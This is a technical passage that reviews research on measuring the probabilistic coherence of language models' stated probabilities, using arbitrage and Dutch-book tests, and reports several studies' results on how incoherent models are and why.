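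Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, are more optimistic. They define a model's degree of belief in a claim using its possible replies to the question "Is it the case that …?" The degree of belief is the total probability of the replies that affirm the claim, divided by the total probability of the replies that affirm or deny it. Keeling and Street reject a very similar formula because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose, because they think a good definition shouldn't settle in advance whether a model says "probably" when its degree of belief is moderate.

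For the same reason, their definition does not force the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. The division makes "yes" and "no" add up to 1 within a single question, but the tester gets the probability of the negation by asking a separate question. If the definition set that probability to 1 minus the probability of the claim, every model would pass this part of the test.

Hofweber and colleagues then ask whether a language model ought to be coherent at all. A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because no standard of rationality applies to it. They think the same is true of a model that has only learned to predict text. The internal states of such a model are defective only if they predict text badly, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. Since people contradict each other in the text the model learns to predict, good prediction may even require incoherence.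 Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states a new purpose, which makes them defective if they are false. Coherence then matters because beliefs that contradict each other cannot all be true.

For probabilities, Hofweber and colleagues rely on James Joyce's 1998 proof that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world. This argument requires an aim at truth but no bets, so it fits a language model better than the classical argument does. Its weak point is the claim that training gives a model's internal states the aim of being true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and it is debatable whether such rewards produce that aim.

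Even if it does, the model has also learned to predict incoherent text. When its answers conflict, an observer can't easily tell whether it has failed to be coherent or has modelled its data correctly. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these cases by training models from scratch on partly synthetic text with a known degree of incoherence. In their first experiments of this kind, the models' probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text.

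### No reasoner knows all of logic

Full coherence is too strict a standard for any finite reasoner. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a bettor who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book against it. For example, a reasoner that hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π can sensibly give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7. But the claim is either true in every possible world or false in every one, so the only coherent probability is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A reasoner that says 0.1 is therefore certain to fail the test, even though one that guesses and says 1 might pass.

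To run the test on this claim, the tester must know the digit and enter it in the matrix of possible worlds. That amounts to grading the answer against the truth, so the test loses its main advantage over calibration.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard for reasoners with limited computing power. Each day the reasoner posts prices for mathematical statements, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies computable in polynomial time. The theorems proved so far leave open some combinations of true and false statements, and a trader's holdings have a possible value under each combination. The reasoner fails if, over unlimited time, some trader's possible gains grow without bound while that trader's possible losses stay bounded.

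The paper proves that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. The algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 0.1 to claims that a distant digit of π has a particular value, as long as no trader can efficiently predict those digits. It also learns to make its probabilities fit the logical relations between statements before it can prove or disprove them. For example, its probabilities that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1 should add up to no more than 1 well before the program finishes.

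This standard cannot grade a language model's answers to a panel because it rules out only unlimited profits over unlimited time, and a finite set of bets at prices between 0 and 1 has a limited profit. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical". It is useful here because it proves that a no-exploitation standard can be precise and achievable without requiring the reasoner to know all of logic.

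A tester can avoid the problem by choosing relations that any competent reasoner should see. Andrews and Sarkar's panel requires a model to treat a return between −1 and 0 as also being between −1 and 1, and limited computing power is no excuse for failing to do so. Dragonevskiy's lower levels of bettor, which are limited to short inferences, serve the same purpose. The excuse becomes more reasonable as the chain of inference lengthens, and it is a good one for a difficult theorem.

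### Which answers belong to one agent?

The coherence test makes sense only for answers that should be treated as one set, because two people who disagree about the weather are not incoherent. The tester can assume that one person's answers form such a set, but has to decide which of a language model's answers do.

Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session, without access to the other questions or answers, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. This also imitates ordinary use, where different users ask different questions. One could object that separate sessions are more like a crowd than a single person. Ten people may each be coherent, but one person's probability of rain and another's probability of no rain can still form an incoherent pair.

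Random sampling has the same effect. Suppose a model gives rain either 0.55 or 0.65 with equal chance, and independently gives no rain either 0.35 or 0.45 with equal chance. The averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are coherent. But in half of all pairs the two answers add up to 0.9 or 1.1, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.05, so the average profit over all pairs is 0.025. The agent is therefore coherent if we define it as the model's average answer, but not if we define it as whatever a user receives on a given occasion. The second definition is the relevant one for a user who asks each question once.

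Assigned roles are a clearer case, because a model asked to play an optimist and then a pessimist should give different probabilities. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, and testing coherence only within it. Andrews and Sarkar do this by telling the model it is a forecaster.

Andrews does not extend this tolerance to different wordings of the same question. If a model gives the same event two probabilities because the tester rephrased the question, that counts as a violation.

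### One claim at two prices

The law of one price requires a model to give the same event the same probability however the question is worded. If the model breaks this law, the bettor can sell it a ticket under the wording with the higher price and buy one from it under the wording with the lower price. The tickets' payoffs cancel whether or not the event happens, so the bettor keeps the difference in price.

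Dragonevskiy's Theorem 7 shows that a model trained to imitate text can break this law because it has learned its task perfectly. For example, a collection might contain 1,000 texts, 500 by an author who always asserts a certain claim and 500 by another who always denies it. The first author writes formally in 350 texts and casually in 150, while the second writes formally in 150 and casually in 350.

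| Style | Texts asserting the claim | Texts denying it | Probability that the text asserts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 350 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Casual | 150 | 350 | 0.3 |

Training to predict text rewards a model for matching these frequencies. A perfect imitator therefore affirms the claim with probability 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. A bettor who sells a ticket at 0.7 and buys one at 0.3 keeps 0.4 whether the claim is true or false. The total stake is two tickets, so the arbitrage profit per unit staked is 0.2. The smallest repair is also 0.2, as the duality result requires, since moving each price by that amount brings both to 0.5.

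In general, if each author uses their preferred style with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, the two prices are $(1+\rho)/2$ and $(1-\rho)/2$. They differ by $\rho$, so the arbitrage profit is $\rho/2$. More text or a larger model does not shrink the gap, because the gap is part of what the model is learning. A test within one style would miss it, because after a formal question the model gives the claim 0.7 and its negation 0.3, which is coherent.

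One objection is that the model's answers are not mistaken, because style in the collection is evidence about the author and a good reasoner uses all the evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the evidence bears on the wrong question. The figure 0.7 is the right probability that a formal text will assert the claim. But users choose the style of their questions, and that choice is usually no evidence of whether the claim is true, so someone who wants to know whether it is true should get the same answer in either style. On this view, the mistake is using a predictor of text as a source of probabilities about the world, and further training would have to compare answers across wordings to correct it.

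The reply is convincing when wordings differ only in style, but someone has to decide which ones do. Dragonevskiy applies the law only to wordings that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent, and they can get this wrong. "Will it rain here tomorrow?" may refer to different places when asked in Finnish and in Portuguese. A worried question about whether a dam has burst may be evidence that something has happened. A model that gives different probabilities for two such wordings may be using information that the tester has overlooked.

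The theorem also applies only to the probability that a model affirms a claim, and a model that states a number in words might behave differently. It does not cover models that have been trained for truthfulness, and such training might remove some of the gap.

### In what sense is the test objective?

The test requires no outcome labels or human ratings. Once the answers, the matrix of possible worlds and the cap on stakes are fixed, everyone who solves the linear program gets the same arbitrage profit. The test is objective to that extent, but the tester chooses the events, the cap, the wording and the logical relations, and these choices can change which model scores better.

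Adding events, which can never lower the arbitrage profit, can raise it for one model and not for another:

| | Rain | No rain | More than 10 mm of rain | Profit on the first two events | Profit on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 |

Model B is more coherent on the smaller panel but less coherent on the larger one because it gives heavy rain a higher probability than rain. A tester could therefore favour either model by choosing the panel.

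The choice of cap on stakes can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model's probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.2 in one city and to 1 in another, while a second model's add up to 1.12 in both. If the total stake is capped at 1, the tester makes 0.10 against the first model and 0.06 against the second. If each bet is capped at 1 separately, the tester makes 0.20 and 0.24. Either cap is acceptable, but the tester should choose one before seeing the answers.

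A mistake in the logical relations is more serious, because it can make a coherent model look incoherent. Everyday "if" sentences often cause this mistake. Suppose a model is asked about a fair die and gives ½ to an even number, ⅙ to a six, and ⅓ to "if the number is even, it is a six". Most people would call all three answers correct. In elementary logic, however, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so an odd number would make this one true. On that reading, its probability is ⅔. A tester who enters it in the matrix this way finds a gap of ⅓, spreads it over three bets, and wrongly reports an arbitrage profit of 0.11.

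Dragonevskiy encountered this problem when testing four small models, which had median profits between 0.345 and 0.500 on questions that involved "if" sentences. Dragonevskiy had expected people's ordinary use of "if" to distort these results and had classed them as exploratory before running the experiment.

Software can also misread a model's answers. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that the software confused with the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. A filter meant to remove unreliable questions missed the error because the models put plenty of probability on the permitted answers. Dragonevskiy found it by comparing the prices of the same claims across question formats, and had to discard the first run. A large arbitrage profit is therefore a reason to check the matrix and the software before attributing the profit to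 the model.

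## How incoherent are current language models, and why?

The share panel from the earlier examples leaves little room for a mistake in the logical relations, because each of its 14 events is built from the same four ranges. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on this panel and found all of them incoherent. The average arbitrage profit differed between models by a factor of about 100, and an irrelevant remark in the prompt could raise it tenfold for a single model.

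### Fifteen models on one panel

The study covers two shares on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. Each query includes a share's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The model then gives the probability of one event, such as the next day's return falling between −1 and 1. The linear program checks every relation the panel implies, while earlier work by Paleka and colleagues checked selected relations between a model's forecasts.

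All the dates fall after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so its training cannot have included the outcomes. Early trials suggested that this model was unusually coherent, and Andrews and Sarkar used it to look for causes. It received 345,500 of the study's 365,100 queries and answered the basic panel five times. The other 14 models each answered it once. They include five Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

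GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would have a profit of 0.25, because its probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 2 and each would have to fall by 0.25 to bring the sum to 1. Mistral Small 3.2's profit was therefore closer to that of always answering 0.5 than to the zero profit of a coherent model. GPT-OSS-120B is also older than stronger models in the study, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so coherence on this panel does not simply follow general ability.

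Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit varied widely between stock-days. It reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, 0.005 on 15 and 0.01 on six.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking them by Brier score and by arbitrage profit gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 could be told apart by arbitrage profit with 95 percent confidence, but only 32 by Brier score.

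Part of this contrast arises because next-day returns are very hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact frequency of every event, but nothing about the particular day, would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205. Most of the score therefore comes from uncertainty that no model can remove. Brier scores might separate the models better on questions where knowledge helps more. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a different prompt might change the order of the models.

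### What raises and lowers the profit

To find causes of incoherence, Andrews and Sarkar varied the queries to GPT-OSS-120B and found that questions connecting several outcomes raised the profit. In one experiment, the model saw the past returns of two shares and gave probabilities for the 14 events of each share and for 16 joint events, such as share A falling below −1 while share B ends between 0 and 1. Adding the joint events to the panel raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit on the basic panel. Events that join several days also raised the profit.

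Because adding events cannot lower the profit, Andrews and Sarkar also compared panels of equal size. Each panel contained the four ranges for share A and four joint events. In the "linked" panels, the joint events split one of share A's ranges into four parts according to share B's return, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" panels, each joint event fell within a different range, so this constraint did not apply. The profit was 0.00097 higher on average in the linked panels, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison for two days.

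The linked panels have a higher profit because they test sums that the dispersed panels leave untested. The higher profit does not mean that linked questions make the model answer worse. The model answers each question in a separate session, so its answers cannot depend on which panel a question belongs to.

Extra information in the prompt can change a model's answers. When Andrews and Sarkar told the model how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range, the profit went down. When they instead told it to count the returns in each range, start from the resulting proportions and then use its judgement, the profit rose sharply. Naming the company raised the profit somewhat, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit a lot, although a headline might be expected to help a forecaster.

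Most of the seven irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar tried also increased incoherence. One note mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and another said "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Incoherence increased most with a note expressing optimism about the share and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even if optimism is weak evidence about the share, the model could have taken it into account and still answered coherently, because the same note accompanied all 14 questions.

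The notes that mention 70 percent may work by pulling every answer towards 0.7. Suppose a model would give an event 0.4 and its complement 0.6 without the note. If the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.7, they become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04. The arbitrage profit is then 0.02, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's average. The note about coffee contains no number, so it must work some other way.

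Asking about all 14 events in one query eliminated almost all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding could cause. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped, but pairing events with little logical connection made the answers less coherent. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent answers when related questions are in the same query. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore treats coherence within one chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate chats.

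Andrews and Sarkar also used the test on forecasts that nobody can score yet. They asked about a share's return on the first trading day after 2, 5 or 10 years, assuming the share was still listed. The ten-year forecasts cannot be given a Brier score until 2035. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 respectively, all more than three times the next-day figure.

### Rounding, random variation and miscounting

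Rounding to four decimal places cannot explain these results, because its limit of 0.00005 is only about a fortieth of GPT-OSS-120B's average profit.

Random variation also seems to explain little in this model, since 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five passes. Averaging the five answers to each question before computing the profit reduced it only modestly, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because averaging lowers the profit only when errors in different passes cancel out. If one pass contains a slip and the other four are coherent, averaging the answers shrinks the slip to a fifth of its size, so the resulting profit is about the same as the average of the five separate profits.

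The worked example from Andrews and Sarkar's share panel suggests a more mundane cause, miscounting. Its probabilities of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt lists 60 returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range. If so, it miscounted in at least one session, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

If the model miscounts one return when asked about an event, but not when asked about its complement, the two probabilities add up to 1/60 more or less than 1. This gives a profit of 0.0083, four times the average, so occasional miscounting could account for much of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. It would explain why supplying the counts helped, and why asking everything in one query helped even more, since the model can then use one count for all 14 answers. The recipe may have done harm because it adds a judgement that the model can make differently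 in each session. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation, and it cannot apply to questions where there is nothing to count.

### Coherent beliefs read through noisy sampling

Incoherence is common on such questions too. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a 2026 workshop paper by Matta and colleagues, reports that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 percent of the time. One explanation, from research on human judgement, is that the underlying probabilities are coherent but the process of producing an answer distorts them.

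Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair, A and B, the models gave separate probabilities for A, for B, and for combinations such as "A and B" or "B and not A". Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight sums that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Three sums of this kind are:

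| Sum that should equal zero | Plus terms minus minus terms | Expected value under noisy sampling, with the numbers below |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.1 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.2 |

When people answer such questions, sums with as many plus terms as minus terms are near zero on average. Sums with one extra plus term are positive, and those with two extra are about twice as high. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four models, with smaller deviations in the larger ones.

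The account they favour is the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$ for an event but can reach it only by imagining $N$ cases and counting those in which the event occurs. With so few cases, the person also relies on a prior expectation, which acts like $\beta$ extra cases where the event occurs and $\beta$ where it doesn't. The average answer is then

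$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With eight imagined cases and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$. On average, an underlying probability of 0.2 becomes 0.26 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.82, so answers move towards 0.5. In the sums, the $\theta$ parts cancel because the underlying probabilities are coherent, but each plus term adds 0.1 and each minus term subtracts 0.1, which produces the values in the table.

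The pattern in the sums does not establish that sampling is the cause because, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, someone who answered 0.5 to everything would also show it, with deviations of 0.5 and 1. As additional evidence, they asked each question five times with random sampling switched on. Answers near 0.5 varied most and those near 0 or 1 varied least. The sampling account predicts this because a count of imagined cases is least stable when the event is as likely as not.

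A rival account, in which the person misreads some of the imagined cases, explains the data as well as the Bayesian Sampler does. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity. They concede that one of these assumptions may fail for individual tokens.

The account fits GPT-OSS-120B poorly, because sampling should make repeated answers vary and most of the model's answers did not. A very large $N$ would make the answers stable, but it would remove both the pull towards 0.5 and the incoherence. A very strong prior would also make them stable, but it would push them all close to 0.5, which would make the model more incoherent than it is.

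Newer results allow a sharper test. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave 160 short texts to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each text had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. Coherent probabilities must average 1/3 on the first question and 2/3 on the second and third, whatever the correct labels are.

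The table shows how far the average answers were from these values. The last column gives the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation.

| Model and elicitation | "The label is X" | "The label is not X" | "The label is Y or Z" | Statement plus negation: average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 | −0.043 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first token | −0.095 | −0.169 | −0.232 | 0.293 |
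| Qwen3.8-27B, number stated in the reply | +0.009 | +0.046 | not asked | 0.122 |

Noisy sampling would pull probabilities towards 0.5, raising those of single labels and lowering those of their complements by the same amount. Jev's answers to "X" and "Y or Z" fit this pattern well, but its answers to "not X", which describes the same event as "Y or Z", do not. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities are too low on average for all three, which a pull towards 0.5 cannot produce. Noisy sampling may therefore describe part of Jev's incoherence, but it is not a general explanation.

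### Trouble with negation

Another proposal attributes incoherence to the way language models handle the word "not". Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that a probability distribution over strings of words cannot treat negation coherently. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1. The strings for "it is raining" and "it is not raining" share this total with every other string, so their probabilities add up to less than the 1 that coherence requires. Logical truths cause a similar problem, because every sentence of the form "not both Q and not Q" should have probability 1, but only one string of a given length can.

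Asher and Bhar's argument is sound for the probabilities a model assigns to strings, but a coherence test uses the probabilities the model states. If a model answers 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation, those answers are coherent however probable the strings "0.6" and "0.4" were. When researchers use token probabilities instead, they usually rescale them, which removes the share lost to other strings. The proof therefore does not show that the answers in Andrews and Sarkar's study had to be incoherent.

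Models do make mistakes with negation, however. In an example from Asher and Bhar, Llama 2 had to compare "A young girl rides her bike" with "This little girl is riding her bike". Its output stated that the second sentence could not be false if the first was true. Under its instructions, this meant that the first entailed the second, but the output labelled the relation neutral. Asher and Bhar's remedy is to calculate a negated sentence's probability by subtracting the original sentence's probability from 1, so that the two always add up to 1.

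Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that the word "not" is only part of the problem. Going by its first token, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. On average, it gave a probability of 0.11 that the label "entailment" applied and only 0.42 that it did not. But its probabilities for complements were even lower when the question said "Y or Z" with no negation, so the model seems to have had trouble with complements in either wording.

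The method of elicitation also matters. When the same model stated its probabilities as numbers, its average violation fell from 0.293 to 0.122 and changed direction, with the model now accepting both a statement and its negation more often than it rejected both. Anyone who attributes the error to how the model represents negation internally would have to explain why it reverses when only the elicitation method changes.

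Jev was more coherent, but its violations were still about five times what its random variation between identical requests would produce. They were largest when it was unsure. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by an average of 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and by 0.018 when that probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Some of this may be due to a general sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as the violation for negation.

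Asking all the questions about a text in one request did not reduce Jev's average violation, which stayed at 0.064. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, became almost coherent when given its whole panel at once. A language model that writes out its answers can compare each one with those before it. Jev may process the questions separately even when they arrive together, but its developer has not published the architecture.

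### The same claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy compared answers across formats as well as within them. Four small models, SmolLM3-3B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, were asked about 600 groups of linked statements. The formats included yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The groups covered negation, paraphrase, conjunction, chains of comparisons and the "if" sentences discussed earlier.

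Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit within a format was below 0.05 in every model. Every model's median was below 0.05, so by that standard the models were close to coherent. Without the "if" sentences, the medians were 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001 for the Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and 0.019 for SmolLM3-3B.

The low medians are misleading, because a model can easily pass some of the tests without understanding anything. A model that assigns probability 1 to every statement satisfies the rules for paraphrase, conjunction and chains of comparisons, and violates only the rule for negation. When Dragonevskiy looked at negation separately, the smallest model had a median profit of 0.47 in the Russian format, close to the maximum of 0.5, and 0.17 in the English format. The largest model had medians of 0.04 in the Russian format and 0.11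 in the English one.

A bettor who bought a ticket on a claim in one format and sold it in the other could guarantee an average profit of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model. The average fell to 0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter model but rose to 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter one. On books that used negation or paraphrase, the bettor's median profit against the largest model was zero for capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. Dragonevskiy suggests that the model's answers change with the format where its knowledge of the facts is uncertain.

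These breakdowns came after the planned test had failed, so they are weaker evidence than a result predicted in advance. The differences between formats are what one would expect from Dragonevskiy's argument about imitating text, but, as Dragonevskiy says, matching a pattern to a theorem afterwards does not test the theorem.

### Newer models and inconsistencies that persist

A model whose answers change when a question is reworded might give answers that scatter around a coherent average, or it might be inconsistent in a way that averaging across rewordings would not remove. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in seven models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

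The test concerns facts that a model has to infer from records. In one item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Judging by its past reports, one newspaper has a probability of 0.258 of being a careful source. The plant has a probability of 0.114 of closing if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

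$$0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer for closure with the probability implied by its other answers. The gap is measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near a probability of 0.5, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

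Some questions appeared in three wordings. Let $\bar r_i$ be the average gap for question $i$ over its three wordings and $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance of the gaps between wordings. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance in $\bar r_i^2$, so Potash subtracted it:

$$\text{persistent gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}},$$

with any negative value under the root set to zero. A model whose answers merely scatter around coherence has a persistent gap near zero.

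| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Variation between wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
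| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models were off by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but apparently for different reasons. GLM 5.3's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging over several wordings should reduce its gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers varied about as much with the wording, but the gaps were centered on values other than zero, so averaging would leave part of the inconsistency. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most questions and far off on a few, which is why its persistent gap is larger than its average gap. The intervals are wide because the persistent gaps are based on only 83 comparisons.

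The largest gaps appeared when the records used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several linked parts. The average gap then reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Simple arithmetic was not the difficulty. The probabilities a model gave to the possible states of a hidden fact typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, even though it gave them in separate sessions. When the records described a single hidden fact and stated every number, no model's average gap was above 0.055.

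Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern of deviations in all four of their models and considered it inherent in models that predict the next word. The models in Potash's study shared no such pattern. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. For most of the models, the persistent gaps also varied between questions much more than they leaned high or low overall. The two studies used different tests, but these results make a single shared bias less plausible and point towards differences in how developers trained the models.

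More reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differ from the others in training, so Potash compared the three wordings of each question within the same model. The wording that led to the longest reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent than the others. Asher and Bhar had argued that the risk of a logical mistake grows with the length of a chain of reasoning, but any extra mistakes in these models' longer chains did not measurably reduce the coherence of their final answers.

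## Can the test cover conditional probabilities and updating on evidence?

Potash's check on the textile plant used conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the plant closes if a certain newspaper is careful. A conditional probability does not belong to a single event, so it has no row of zeros and ones in the matrix of possible worlds. De Finetti solved this by using a bet that is called off if the condition is false. With that bet, the coherence test covers all the conditional probabilities a model states at one time. Testing how a model changes its probabilities when evidence arrives requires further assumptions, and some published tests of updating compare the model's probabilities with a correct answer instead of with each other.

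### Bets that can be called off

Let B be the event that a storm reaches a town tonight and A the event that the town loses power. A ticket on A given B costs $c$. If the storm reaches the town, the ticket pays 1 if the power fails and nothing if it doesn't. If the storm doesn't reach the town, the seller refunds the price. The model's probability of A given B is the price at which it would buy or sell this ticket.

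*Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* explains that de Finetti treated the sentence "if B, then A" in the same way. It is true if A and B both happen, false if B happens without A, and void if B does not happen. This removes the false alarm in the earlier die example, because an odd number now voids the bet on "if the number is even, it is a six". The answers ½, ⅙ and ⅓ are then coherent.

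A bettor can imitate the called-off ticket by combining ordinary ones. Skyrms describes the combination as a bet on "A and B" together with a bet against B. Let $q$ be the model's price for B and $r$ its price for "A and B". The bettor buys one ticket on "A and B" and sells $c$ tickets on B.

| Possible world | Profit on the called-off ticket | Profit on the ordinary tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, power fails | $1-c$ | $1-c-(r-cq)$ |
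| Storm, power holds | $-c$ | $-c-(r-cq)$ |
| No storm | $0$ | $-(r-cq)$ |

The two columns differ by $r-cq$ in every world. If that amount is not zero, the bettor can buy the cheaper version, sell the dearer one and keep the difference. Coherence therefore requires $r=cq$, which is the product rule:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(B)\times P(A\mid B).$$

For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the storm, 0.6 to a power failure given the storm, and 0.4 to both together. The product rule requires 0.3 for both, so the ticket on both events is too expensive and the bettor sells it.

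| Possible world | Sell "A and B" at 0.4 | Buy 0.6 of a ticket on B at 0.5 | Buy "A given B" at 0.6 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, power fails | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Storm, power holds | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| No storm | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

The stakes add up to 2.6 tickets, so the arbitrage profit is about 0.038. The linear program still finds such books, because the profit on a called-off ticket is proportional to the stake.

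Averaging repeated answers is riskier, however, when the panel includes conditional questions, because it can turn coherent sets of answers into an incoherent one. The product rule multiplies two answers together, so the coherent sets no longer form a convex region. Suppose a model's answers for B, for A given B, and for A and B together are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04 in one session and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64 in another. Each set is coherent, but the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34, and the product rule requires the last to be 0.25.

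The test is also weak when the condition is improbable. If a model gives the storm a probability of 0.01 and the storm with a power failure 0.001, its probability of a power failure given the storm should be 0.1. A model that says 0.9 is far off, yet the same three bets guarantee it a loss of only 0.008 before the cap on stakes is applied, because the storm will almost certainly not happen and the seller will then refund the called-off ticket. If the model gives the storm a probability of zero, any conditional probability passes the test.

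### From supposing to learning

The product rule links probabilities stated at the same time. As Skyrms notes, the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that it doesn't settle what someone should believe after learning something new. A model could assign a power failure a probability of 0.6 given a storm, then 0.4 once the storm has arrived, and be coherent both times. Conditionalization forbids this. It requires that after learning B and nothing more, the new probability of A should equal the old probability of A given B.

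David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose the model gives the storm a probability of 0.5 today. The bettor sells the model a ticket on A given B for 0.6 and a fifth of a ticket on B for 0.1. If there is no storm, the bettor refunds the 0.6 and keeps the 0.1. If there is a storm, the bettor pays out 0.2 on B, losing 0.1 on that bet. The bettor then buys a ticket on A from the model for 0.4, having sold one for 0.6. The payoffs on A cancel, and the bettor again ends up 0.1 ahead. Skyrms sees the same fault here as in an ordinary Dutch book, because the model has put two prices on one conditional bet, one available now and the other by waiting.

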